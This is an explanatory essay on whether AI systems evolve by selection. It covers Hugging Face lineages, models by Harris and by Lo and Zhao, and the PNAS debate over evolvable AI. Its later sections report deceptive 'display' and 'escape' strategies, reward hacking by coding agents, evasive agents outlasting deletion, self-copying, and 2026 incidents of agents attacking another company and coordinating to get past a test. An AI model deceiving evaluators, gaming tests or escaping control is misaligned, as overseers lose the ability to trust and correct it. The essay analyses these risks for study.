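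Data from one generation can show that selection occurred, but not that it continued. The Price equation describes a change that has already happened, and both of its terms may differ in the next generation. Complex traits take many rounds of selection to evolve, so researchers would have to check whether the same trait keeps predicting how many offspring a model has in later generations.

Most lines of descent on Hugging Face are too short for this. For each of the 29,286 models with both a parent and offspring, Wei and colleagues counted how many new models were built on it and how many on its parent in the 90 days after the model's release. If developers build 10 new models on a fine-tune and 30 on its parent, the fine-tune scores (10 − 30)/40, or −0.5. Scores can range from −1 to 1. The average was −0.53, which means that developers usually built on the parent instead.

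Cumulative selection requires later models to build on a fine-tune's improvements, and a low score means that they mostly don't. It doesn't mean that the fine-tune failed, because its parent may be one of the world's most famous models. Laufer and colleagues found exceptions in a number of models almost 40 generations from the start of their family, and these long lines are the best places to look for cumulative selection.

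### What the records leave out

The existing data show that open models vary, resemble their parents in some traits, and leave very unequal numbers of descendants. At least one heritable trait probably affects those numbers, which would mean that some natural selection is taking place. But the lineage studies do not establish which traits selection favours or how strongly, and several gaps in the records make this hard to find out.

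The first gap is in records of parentage. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their origins. Wei and colleagues note that the site may also show no link between major versions, such as Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen3, despite their clear continuity.

Missing records of parentage can create the appearance of selection. Suppose that models with permissive licences and models with restrictive ones both have an average of two fine-tunes. Developers name the parent 60 per cent of the time when its licence is permissive but only 40 per cent of the time when it is restrictive, perhaps because some of them are breaking its terms. The records will then show 1.2 fine-tunes per permissive model and 0.8 per restrictive one, so permissive models will appear to have 50 per cent more fine-tunes even though the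 true averages are equal.

Researchers can fill some of these gaps from the weights. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* shows that models that are closer in a family tree tend to have more similar weights, and uses this to reconstruct the trees. The method needs access to the weights, so outsiders cannot use it on the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Deletions and past popularity are also hard to study. A snapshot of Hugging Face omits models that their owners have deleted and fine-tunes that companies kept private. The site gives a model's total downloads without a history, so Bhandari and colleagues began recording the totals every day in September 2024.

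For the debate about selfish AI, the most serious gap is in evidence about behaviour. Researchers cannot tell from licences and language tags whether a model flatters people, deceives them or resists being switched off. They would have to test parents and offspring directly, then check whether the models that behave this way have more fine-tunes. Testing on this scale is feasible. Kahana and colleagues could usually find one of the top few models in a family using an average of only 50 questions per model. Detecting a rare behaviour would take many more.

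## Does evolutionary theory still apply when AI designs its successors?

Most of the family trees on Hugging Face grew because people modified existing models. If AI systems did that work instead, the traits of new models would depend on what older models designed as well as on what people chose to run. Kenneth Harris, of University College London, published a mathematical model of this process in April 2026. Lo and Zhao, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed in November with a model of how fast such systems could adapt.

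Biologists developed standard evolutionary theory for mutations that are small, arise regardless of whether they are useful, and are roughly reversible. If a mutation changes one letter of DNA, a later mutation can change it back. A population therefore tends to settle into a stable mix, in which selection removes harmful mutations as fast as new ones arise.

Even in this theory, the type with the most offspring does not always win. Suppose type A leaves ten offspring but is so sensitive to mutation that nine of them cannot breed. Type B leaves three, and mutations stop only one in five from breeding. A replaces itself, while B grows by a factor of 2.4 each generation. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because B sits on a broad, low hill in the fitness landscape and A on a narrow peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

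An AI that designs its successor could change almost everything in one generation, and would intend the changes as improvements. It would also be very unlikely to return to an old design by accident. Harris calculates that one terabyte of memory can hold any one of about 10^2,408,239,965,312 different programs. Nearly all of them would crash or do nothing useful, but so many remain that a population of AIs could keep moving through new designs without ever settling into a stable mix.

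### A tree of possible programs

Harris replaces the fitness landscape with a tree. The founding program is at the root, and each branch leads from a program to a successor it might design. Each program determines the probabilities of its own branches, because a computer only carries out the code it is given. Humans determine fitness, which in this model is the computing power they allocate to a program's descendants, so they can refuse to run a successor even though they can't control what an AI proposes.

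Suppose the founder has a fitness of 2 and designs program X with probability 0.75 and program Y with probability 0.25. One unit of the founder produces 1.5 units of X and 0.5 of Y. If X has a fitness of 1 and Y a fitness of 4, the next generation contains 1.5 units descended from X and 2 from Y. Y's line makes up 57 per cent of the population, although the founder designed X three times as often.

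A program's immediate fitness says little about its long-term success, so Harris defines a *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which a program's line of descendants grows per generation in the long run. If Z(s) is the size of the line after *s* generations, starting from one unit, the lineage exponent is the value that

Z(s)^(1/s)

approaches as *s* increases. (If the line's growth keeps fluctuating over longer and longer periods, there may be no such value.)

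For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. A's line grows to 3 units and stays there, while B's reaches 3.4 after four generations and keeps growing. B designs better successors, so its line has a higher lineage exponent (1.5, compared with 1 for A's) and grows larger in the long run.

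A descendant can never have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, since everything that descends from the child also descends from the parent. But it can have a lower one, and any line whose exponent falls below the founder's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. Harris illustrates this with a founder of fitness 1 whose two possible successors have fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5. The next step raises or lowers fitness by 0.25, the one after by 0.125, and so on. A line that improves every time approaches a fitness of 2, but one that starts with the worse successor can never get above 1, so its share of the population shrinks toward zero.

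### When fitness rises and when it falls

The model doesn't guarantee that AI systems that design their own successors will keep getting fitter. For example, in a tree with a single branch, each program designs exactly one successor, which could be half as fit as its parent. Fitness would then fall from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, and approach zero. Selection can't prevent this because each generation contains only one program. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole decline.

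An AI might design worse successors because it misjudged what humans would reward. A temporary decline in quality could also be a step towards something better, as when programs in Avida lost a simpler function just before they gained a complex one.

Harris proves that average fitness will rise to the highest reachable value if two conditions hold. The first is that reachable fitness has an upper limit. The second, which Harris calls *η-locking*, is that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself.

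Adding locking to the single-branch tree reverses the result. Suppose a tenth of each program's offspring are locked copies and the rest are the next, less fit design. Locked copies of the founder make up 10 per cent of the population after one generation, 18 per cent after two and 93 per cent after five. Their share rises even though their number does not, because the rest of the population shrinks. In a tree where some designs improve, locked copies of the best design so far also gain share until a better design overtakes them.

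Average fitness can go up and down forever under the weaker condition that every program has some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. The limit on fitness matters too. Without it, a new program could be so successful that its successors far outnumbered all the locked copies, even if most of those successors were failures.

Exact copying is realistic for AI models, but it is less realistic to assume that a copy's fitness never changes. A chatbot that attracted millions of users in 2023 would attract few today, because people now have better ones to choose from.

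High fitness also does not guarantee safety. If a million copies are running and 99.999 per cent of them are close to the highest reachable fitness, one of the other ten may still cause a catastrophe. Harris shows that expected usefulness settles at the level predicted from the highest fitness only if there is a limit to how much harm a program can do and programs of nearly equal fitness are, on average, nearly equally useful.

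### When deception adds to fitness

Harris then splits fitness into two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the humans who allocate computing power. If fitness is the sum of the two, and the locking and upper-limit conditions hold, evolution pushes both to their highest reachable values.

Suppose capability can add up to 10 to an AI's fitness and deception up to 2. A fully capable, honest AI has a fitness of 10, while an equally capable but fully deceptive one has a fitness of 12, so the deceptive AI's line grows 20 per cent faster each generation. If one AI in a thousand is deceptive at the start, deceptive AIs will be in the majority after 38 generations.

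"Deception" here means anything that gets an AI more computing power by misleading its evaluators, whether or not the AI intends to deceive. The result does not refute Boudry's view that today's chatbots gain no copies by fooling people, because the proof assumes that deceivers do gain.

The proof also assumes that deception carries no penalty and that capability and deception are inherited separately. But the same skill at predicting people might contribute to both, so selecting for capability could increase deception even if deception itself gave no advantage. Detection could reverse deception's advantage, as with the law-breaking agents in Hendrycks's example. Here, evaluators would have to delete more than a sixth of the deceptive AIs in each generation.

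Punishment can backfire, however, if evaluators make mistakes. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI. Self-directed AI puts all its resources into reproducing. Compliant AI gives up 10 per cent of its copies to help humans. A "display" type gives up 15 per cent to look compliant, and an "escape" type gives up 20 per cent to reproduce where humans can't penalise it. Evaluators misjudge the self-directed and compliant types 10 per cent of the time, and any AI they judge to be self-directed loses some of its copies as a penalty. The table shows how many copies each type makes, as a fraction of what a self-directed AI would make without penalties.

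| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

With these numbers, compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, an AI loses less by accepting the penalty than by helping. Above it, compliant AI loses so many copies to mistaken punishment that it does worse than AI that spends resources on looking compliant and never gets caught.

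More accurate evaluation would help more than harsher penalties. If evaluators made half as many mistakes, compliance would beat display and escape however severe the penalty. But the model may overstate how well deception works, because its evaluators never detect the display type.

### Would objective tests remove the problem?

As a remedy, Harris proposes basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. An AI would then gain nothing by charming or misleading a human evaluator. Harris accepts that the AI might still engage in *reward hacking*, scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

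Experimental evidence supports the concern about judgment. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that an audience would prefer. They measured how often the models produced five kinds of undesirable output, such as false claims about products, before and after two types of training. The rate rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. One model's sales pitches misrepresented the product 0.91 per cent of the time before training and 1.43 per cent afterwards. In the two exceptions, the other model spread less disinformation on social media after training.

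The audience in this experiment was a language model playing 20 different people. If an automated judge can be persuaded much as a person can, then automating the judge is not enough. Harris's remedy needs a criterion that does not depend on a judge's impression, such as whether a program gives the right answer.

Even then, a good score can be misleading. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data-reading program to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each separate feature. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on tasks that took under 10,000 lines of code, but 100 points on some that took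 more than 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

Cheating explains only part of this gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that some agents lacked the skill to make the features work together. But the cause makes no difference to selection. If developers copied whichever agent passed the largest number of visible tests, they would copy the agent whose compiler looked up its answers as readily as one whose compiler worked.

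This raises a difficulty for locking, which preserves whatever scores highest. Zhao and colleagues tried several search methods, including one that always kept the best scorer so far. That method produced the largest gap with OpenAI's Codex agent, but with another agent, OpenCode, it did better than a branching search. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap.

Objective criteria remove the reward for misleading a human evaluator, but a person who trusts the test results may still be misled. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team argues that every automated check is only a stand-in for what people want, and that no fixed check remains effective as models improve. If so, developers will have to keep changing their tests. That would change a locked copy's fitness, so Harris's proof that fitness reaches its highest value would no longer apply.

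### Three speeds of adaptation

Harris's model shows where evolution may lead, but not how quickly. Lo and Zhao study speed by asking how a population recovers when its environment changes.

They assume that everyone in a generation faces the same risk. For example, a plant might produce some seeds that survive only in wet years and others only in dry years. If 70 per cent of years are wet, a plant whose seeds all need rain will do well until the first dry year, then die out. In the long run, the fastest-growing line is the one in which 70 per cent of seeds suit wet years. Copies of an AI model can face a similar risk, because a single fault may affect all of them at once.

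Let *p* be the probability of a wet year and *f* the share of seeds that suit one. *Growth regret* is the long-run growth that a line loses in each generation because *f* differs from *p*:

Growth regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

For p = 0.7 and f = 0.5, the regret is 0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.6), or about 0.082. Each generation typically leaves the line about 8 per cent smaller than the best mix would have, and after 28 generations the line is about a tenth of the size it would have reached with that mix. Regret falls quickly as *f* approaches *p*. At f = 0.6, half as far from the best value, it is 0.022, about a quarter as much.

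Lo and Zhao start with a population in which a few individuals already have the best behaviour for the new environment and the rest have the old behaviour. They compare three ways of adapting:

- *Darwinian:* Each line keeps its inherited behaviour, so the population improves only as the better-adapted line spreads.
- *Lamarckian:* Individuals in the poorly adapted line also learn. In each generation they close a fixed fraction, λ, of the gap between their behaviour and the best one, and their offspring inherit the improvement.
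- *Agent-directed:* Before learning, the agent also generates several variants of itself, and an evaluator keeps the best. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to some maximum.

Suppose the best value rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and λ is 0.1. Learning alone moves the old behaviour from 0.4 to 0.42 in one generation. If the agent first tries a variant that closes a quarter of the gap, its behaviour moves to 0.45, and learning then takes it to 0.465.

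Lo and Zhao simulated this change 200,000 times. One individual in 10,000 was well adapted at the start, and variants could close up to half the gap. The table shows the average number of generations each method needed.

| Growth regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
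| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow in this model mainly because the well-adapted line starts out rare. The model has no mutation, so if the best behaviour were absent at the start, selection would never produce it. Learning avoids this problem by improving the majority directly.

In the long run, agent-directed adaptation is fastest and Darwinian adaptation slowest, provided that

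λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

where Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. In the simulations Δ was 0.081, so learning had to close at least 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. When λ was only 0.01, Lamarckian adaptation took 223 generations to remove 99 per cent of the regret, compared with 145 for natural selection alone.

Learning can slow a population down because it makes the two lines more alike, which leaves selection less difference to act on. When learning is the slower process, it weakens selection without fully making up for the lost speed.

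Agent-directed adaptation outperforms Lamarckian adaptation without any such condition, but largely because of how the model is built. The model gives it an extra step, search, that always moves behaviour in the right direction. Real self-modification is less reliable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, about half the new agents could no longer edit code. The ranking is also based on generations rather than hours, so it could change if each round of search took much longer than a round of learning.

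### More search in the wrong direction

The discussion so far has assumed that the evaluator correctly identifies the best variant. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent then approaches that target as fast as it would have approached the right one, and its measured performance keeps improving.

Suppose the best value is 0.7, but the evaluator rewards behaviour close to 0.5. An agent that starts at 0.6 has a true growth regret of 0.022. As its behaviour moves towards 0.5, its true regret rises to 0.082. The evaluator's measure of regret falls from 0.020 to zero over the same change, so anyone who saw only that measure would think the agent was improving.

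Trying more variants makes this happen sooner. With the learning rate and maximum step used above, an agent that tries one variant per generation has, on average, 31 per cent of its initial distance from the wrong target left after three generations, while an agent that tries five has 14 per cent left. More search finds the variant that the evaluator rates highest, but it doesn't show whether the evaluator is right.

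Lo and Zhao mention an agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it.

An evaluator can also mislead by leaving something out. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) presents a related model of agents that learn to obey a rule of conduct among people, then train in a sandbox, a closed test environment that rewards only finished tasks. Sandbox training can undo the earlier learning. If learning is cumulative, an agent with more training in the rule takes proportionally longer in the sandbox to lose it.

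In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection eventually corrects the population, because reproduction depends on what happens in the real environment, not on the evaluator's score. If one individual in 10,000 has the right behaviour, 0.7, and the rest have settled at 0.5, the right behaviour typically becomes more common than the wrong one after about 112 generations. If the rest had settled at 0.69, this would take nearly 40,000 generations, although the smaller error would also do less damage in each generation.

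Lo and Zhao's correction works only if the evaluator does not control reproduction. In Harris's model, the people who judge an AI also decide how much computing power its descendants receive, so selection reinforces their mistakes. The two models reach different conclusions about selection because they assume that different things determine fitness. Developers who copy whichever AI scores best on their own tests are in the situation Harris describes. Customers could still provide the correction if they can tell that a highly rated AI does poor work and are free to switch.

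### Selection or optimisation?

Both models leave out much that might matter. In Harris's model, AI systems do not communicate, form alliances or change their designs in response to rivals or humans. Its tree also rules out combining two programs, although Hugging Face already lists thousands of merged models. In Lo and Zhao's model, the learning rate, the amount of search and the evaluator's target all stay fixed, so an agent never gets better at improving itself, which excludes the feedback behind many predictions of very rapid progress. Neither paper estimates its key quantities from real AI systems, so the results show what would follow from certain conditions, but not whether or when those conditions will hold.

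Harris's proof about fitness depends on natural selection in the minimal sense, with locked copies providing the inheritance. The proof models breeding, because humans set fitness.

The warning about deception applies to any process that maximises a score, whether or not anything reproduces. If deception raises the score, the process will tend to increase deception. El and Zou found that misrepresentation increased even though they bred no population of models. Someone who denies that AI evolves therefore still has reason to worry about evaluators who reward deception.

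The same is true of Lo and Zhao's result about wrong targets. Learning and search move the agent towards the evaluator's target even if there is only one line, so that selection cannot act. In their model, natural selection is a possible remedy for the error rather than its cause.

The Price equation still describes a population of AI systems that design their successors, since it applies however the changes arise. But most of the change may be in the transmission term. In the first generation of Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian example, learning moves the population's average behaviour from 0.40 to 0.42, while selection alone would be expected to move it by about 0.000003. Selection would become much stronger if the well-adapted line had time to spread, but by then learning would have removed most of the difference between the lines.

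## How close is AI to evolving outside human control?

In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power each AI system receives. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are most worried about AI systems that could obtain computing power and reproduce without anyone's permission. *PNAS* published their paper on 20 April 2026, and Boudry's objections led to an exchange that lasted into July. Both sides think AI evolving outside human control would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is.

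### The warning about evolvable AI

Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI (eAI) as AI systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". Components include weights and prompts, learning rules determine how a system changes with experience, and deployment conditions include where it runs. The definition requires only that these can evolve, so an AI system could meet it before any population of such systems had evolved.

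The same AI could pass from the *breeder scenario*, in which humans control reproduction, to the *ecosystem scenario*, in which that control erodes. Suppose a company breeds agents for skill at programming, and one of them copies itself to a computer outside the company's control. That copy's success then depends on finding computers to run on and avoiding deletion, regardless of its score on the company's tests.

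Müller and colleagues think several trends are pushing AI towards open-ended evolution, including automated searches for better prompts and models, learning rules that improve themselves, and agents that deploy themselves. Self-deployment matters most for control, because an agent that decides where and when to run makes some of the decisions a breeder would otherwise make. A search for better prompts is still breeding if people choose the scoring rule.

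The paper also disputes the usual milestone for dangerous AI, which is artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks. It says, in a passage Boudry quotes, that a more critical point may be when AI becomes complex enough to evolve further complexity. If so, intelligence tests could miss the danger.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that an efficient self-replicating AI system would "sooner or later" divert resources that people need to survive, because AI systems and people rely on some of the same resources, such as electricity. This follows if the copying continues unchecked. A population that defenders kept small would be a nuisance but would not use much electricity.

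Müller and colleagues compare the possible arrival of eAI to the *major transitions* in evolution, a concept Szathmáry developed with the biologist John Maynard Smith. Rainey distinguishes transitions that only change how information is stored and passed on from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Moving heredity from DNA to digital files would be a change in storage. To create a higher-level unit, AI systems that had reproduced separately would have to start reproducing as a group.

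Szathmáry warns in the announcement that eAI could "replace or at least dominate humans". The history of major transitions only partly supports this, because older forms of life often survive them. Bacteria are still abundant more than a billion years after complex cells appeared. The comparison also concerns how large the change would be, so it can't be used to estimate when it would happen.

### Why partial control could backfire

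The paper's most distinctive argument is that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for the ability to escape control. Antibiotics have this effect on bacteria because they kill the susceptible ones and leave more room for the resistant ones.

Suppose 1,000 unauthorised agents are running, and one of them is unusually good at hiding. Each round, every agent copies itself once, and defenders then delete 60 per cent of the ordinary agents but only 20 per cent of the evasive ones. On average, the ordinary group shrinks to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times its size each round, while the evasive group grows to 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 times its size.

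After nine rounds only about 200 agents are left, and the defenders might think they are winning. But the evasive agents are in the majority after ten rounds, and the total passes 1,000 again after fifteen. (The evasive line could also die out by chance in the first few rounds, when it has few members.)

However, selection for evasion does not guarantee that evasion will succeed. If the defenders delete 95 per cent of the ordinary agents and 60 per cent of the evasive ones, the evasive agents' relative advantage rises from twofold to eightfold. Yet both kinds die out, because their numbers are multiplied by 0.1 and 0.8 each round. Imperfect control can therefore work, provided that no variant, including any new one, leaves an average of more than one survivor per round. This is hard to achieve against living things. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only infectious disease humans have eradicated.

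Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they do not favour deception. According to the HUN-REN announcement, control over reproduction must be centralised, "absolute and complete". Nobody can impose such control on open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so it could apply only to later models or to the computers that run models.

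They also recommend running evolving AI in an isolated sandbox and releasing the results only after testing. *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post about the paper, raises the concern that a deceptive system might trick its testers into releasing it. This concern is reasonable if testers release many variants over time and breed from those that pass, because passing would then increase a variant's fitness whether it was safe or only appeared safe.

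### Boudry's letter and the authors' answer

Boudry replied in a letter to *PNAS* called *Domesticated, not feral*. According to Müller and colleagues, who quote the letter, he considers their "assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" overstated. In the longer essay on which the letter is based, Boudry argues that people have always controlled AI's reproduction and that no agent reproduces on its own in the wild. He thinks a desire for self-preservation would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. This leaves out the possibility, which Drexler accepts, that AI could learn self-preserving behaviour from human writing.

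The two sides also argued about an analogy with COVID-19. The paper had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", after the Chinese city where doctors first identified the disease. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had undergone hundreds of millions of years of selection in bats and other animals, whereas AI has been domesticated from the start. The authors replied that they meant scientists already knew the routes by which animal viruses reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all the routes.

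Boudry's point about the virus's history matters for traits that only cumulative selection can produce. But developers already train AI systems to find weaknesses in computers, so an escaped system could have skills that help it spread even if it had never undergone selection in the wild.

The authors' reply makes a similar argument about deception. They say it gives AI systems leverage over people "whether evolved or emerging from training". AI systems could use that leverage to become able to replicate with heritable variation, and evolution could then begin. Boudry objects that present-day deception did not evolve, but this argument does not require that it did. However, nobody has shown that deception leads to replication in this way.

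Their most general argument is an appeal to precaution. They quote the principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that this principle counts the risks of a new technology but neglects the harm of doing without it. For example, Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots. But Boudry recognises that risks of irreversible catastrophe may call for a stricter rule.

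Despite these differences, both sides accept that if AI systems reproduce in the wild without supervision and pass on their variations, selection can make them dangerous. Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, and he finds it plausible that some will eventually go feral, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. The two sides disagree about how soon this could happen and how much damage it would do.

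Uncertainty about the timing is a stronger argument for some measures than for others. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would disrupt little, since few people have a legitimate use for them. Complete central control over the copying of AI would disrupt far more, because many researchers and businesses rely on open-weight models. Someone who accepts the Rio Declaration's wording could support the ban now and still ask for more evidence before supporting complete control.

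### Would feral AI be like a computer virus?

Boudry expects feral AI to start an arms race in which neither side wins permanently, and considers computer viruses the closest analogue. The designer of a new virus may gain a temporary advantage, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection. But defenders update their protection long before every computer is infected. This contest has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe.

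Even so, cyberattacks cost trillions of dollars a year worldwide, according to Sourbut (2026) in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, though he regards the problem as largely manageable. Computer viruses can also be hard to eliminate. *Personality self-replicators*, a forum post from early 2026, gives the example of the malicious program Emotet. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again.

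According to the same post, computer viruses copy themselves easily but cannot adapt to obstacles their programmers did not foresee, whereas an AI agent can look for a way around an obstacle and try again if it fails. This difference makes the precedent less reassuring, because defenders would face new tactics even before selection had produced any.

The speed of copying matters too. Suppose an AI starts as one copy and defenders need ten days to respond. If the number of copies doubles every day, the defenders will face about 1,000 copies. If it doubles every hour, there is time for 240 doublings, and the copies will fill every computer they can reach long before the defenders respond. Boudry thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's survival only if it improved itself so fast that it won before anyone could react, and he considers that very unlikely.

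Boudry acknowledges the worrying precedent of prehistoric humans, who drove several large animal species to extinction even though predators rarely kill off all their prey. But those animals had no clever allies, whereas he expects people to use docile AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. This answer assumes that the docile systems will be capable enough to win and that people can trust them to do it.

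A reader of Boudry's essay suggested another reason for optimism. Feral dogs keep many traits that breeders gave their ancestors and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, so feral AI might also start out docile. This would help most in the early generations, before selection had changed the AI much, and not at all if criminals had bred it to attack computers.

### What self-copying establishes

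As evidence that the danger is near, Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. They say this self-copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that the servers in one such study contained vulnerabilities placed there deliberately, so the result may not hold for well-defended computers.

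These tests show that an AI system can copy itself. This removes one obstacle to the ecosystem scenario, because breeders must be able to control reproduction. It matters less for Lewontin's conditions, which do not require self-copying.

Self-copying does not show that there is heritable variation. If an agent makes 1,000 exact copies of itself, some may last longer because they happen to be on neglected computers, but their own copies will not inherit that advantage.

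How easily variation arises depends on what an agent copies. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents like those that run on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program. Each agent's distinctive traits come from about 50 kilobytes of text, including its instructions. The weights of a large model take up about a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. An agent that copies only its text files can therefore spread more easily. It can also rewrite those files, so that its copies inherit the changes.

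But such an agent still needs access to a language model, which it does not carry with it. If a company runs that model, it can try to cut the agent off. Agents that used an open-weight model would be harder to stop, since no single company could block them. Selection on the text files also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the agents can get better at spreading only as far as the model's abilities allow.

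Variation must also affect how widely agents spread. An agent might rewrite its instructions in a more formal tone and pass that tone on to its copies without changing how many copies it leaves. The forum post says that copying on a significant scale would put agents in "an evolutionary regime", in which the fittest survive, spread and mutate. This is plausible if some changes help agents find computers or avoid detection, but observers would have to check that agents with those changes leave more copies.

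Finally, the copies must make copies of their own. Suppose each agent makes an average of 0.8 copies before someone deletes it. One escaped agent then leads to an average of five agents in total, counting itself (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on), and the line dies out. If the average is 1.2, the expected number of copies in the fiftieth generation is about 9,100. A test in which an agent copies itself once does not show which case applies.

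One round of selection can still do harm if a dangerous trait already exists, as with the nanodevices that lacked a stop circuit. The gaps in the evidence therefore count most strongly against predictions that AI will soon evolve complex new abilities in the wild. They are less reassuring about a capable agent that escapes and spreads without changing.

### Unauthorised AI activity in 2026

In May 2026, METR, a research institute that tests AI models, reported on how AI companies use unreleased models internally. According to Robert Wiblin, METR concluded that models could now run small "rogue deployments" to pursue goals their developers might not share.

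Two months later, OpenAI said that its models had escaped human control and hacked another company, Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that some observers called the event a "warning shot". Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported METR's finding that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days in July. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, trying to work out how to get past a hacking test.

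These numbers are alarming, but they are not evidence of reproduction, because a company can start hundreds of agents at once. One of Boudry's readers argued that the agents were using replication strategies, since they set up many short-lived computing environments to avoid detection. But temporary copies cannot evolve by natural selection unless some of them produce further copies that inherit their differences.

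In September, independent researchers found traces of what seemed to be a separate group of OpenAI agents on at least 12 more websites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that made nearly 30 edits to a teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, leaving links to help each other with tasks. Others exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a problem about cancer statistics. The agents' activity and messages spread to new places, but Nolan does not report any agent copying itself.

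The messages are a better candidate for evolution than the agents. If one agent posts a trick and others adopt it, the trick spreads horizontally and could outlast the agent that invented it. To demonstrate selection, researchers would need to show that agents adopted some tricks more often than others because of what the tricks did, and then passed them on. The messages from the July attack might be enough for such a study.

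The incidents weaken Boudry's case in a different way. Developers controlled these agents' reproduction, which makes them domesticated by his definition, yet the agents still did things nobody had authorised. If companies cannot keep agents from breaking into other computers, their control over reproduction may be less secure than he assumes. Sourbut made a similar distinction in October, writing that AI had already broken into systems and out of containment, while "full escape" remained hypothetical but perhaps nearby.

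The same month, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, warned that small AI models might soon be able to copy themselves between household devices such as smart televisions. According to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), Anthropic based the warning on controlled experiments and did not demonstrate an AI worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself) in the wild. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. But if AI could run on household devices, shutting it out of data centres would no longer be enough to stop it.

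None of these reports describes a population of AI systems in the wild that copy themselves, inherit variations and spread at different rates because of those variations. So there is no public evidence that the ecosystem scenario has begun, though its early steps looked less remote at the end of 2026 than they had in April.

### Checking whether a system can evolve

Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" to help regulators tell which AI systems can evolve. It assesses whether an AI system and its surroundings contain a working evolutionary loop, and covers at least five properties, which the table compares with the conditions for natural selection.

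| Property to assess | Matching condition | What remains to be measured |
|---|---|---|
| The system replicates or creates new instances on its own | Reproduction | Whether the new instances reproduce in turn |
| Prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist heritably | Inheritance | How reliably copies keep them |
| The system can change through rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or self-modification | Variation | Whether the changes affect copying |
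| Rewards, market performance, evasion or other pressures favour some variants | Differences in fitness | How large the differences are, and which traits cause them |
| The system has access to browsers, cloud resources, robots or similar | None | Whether people can still stop it from reproducing |

The first property is stricter than Lewontin's conditions, which allow people to do the copying. The last property is not required for evolution, but it helps separate the two scenarios. The Darwin Gödel Machine has versions of the first four properties, but its agents ran in an isolated environment and had little chance to spread beyond it.

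Continual Harness, the system Rana and Singh use to show why the assessment is urgent, does not yet amount to evolution. Its agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run, which is transformational change, as with Live-SWE-Agent. This change would become part of an evolutionary loop if the agent were copied and its copies kept different revisions.

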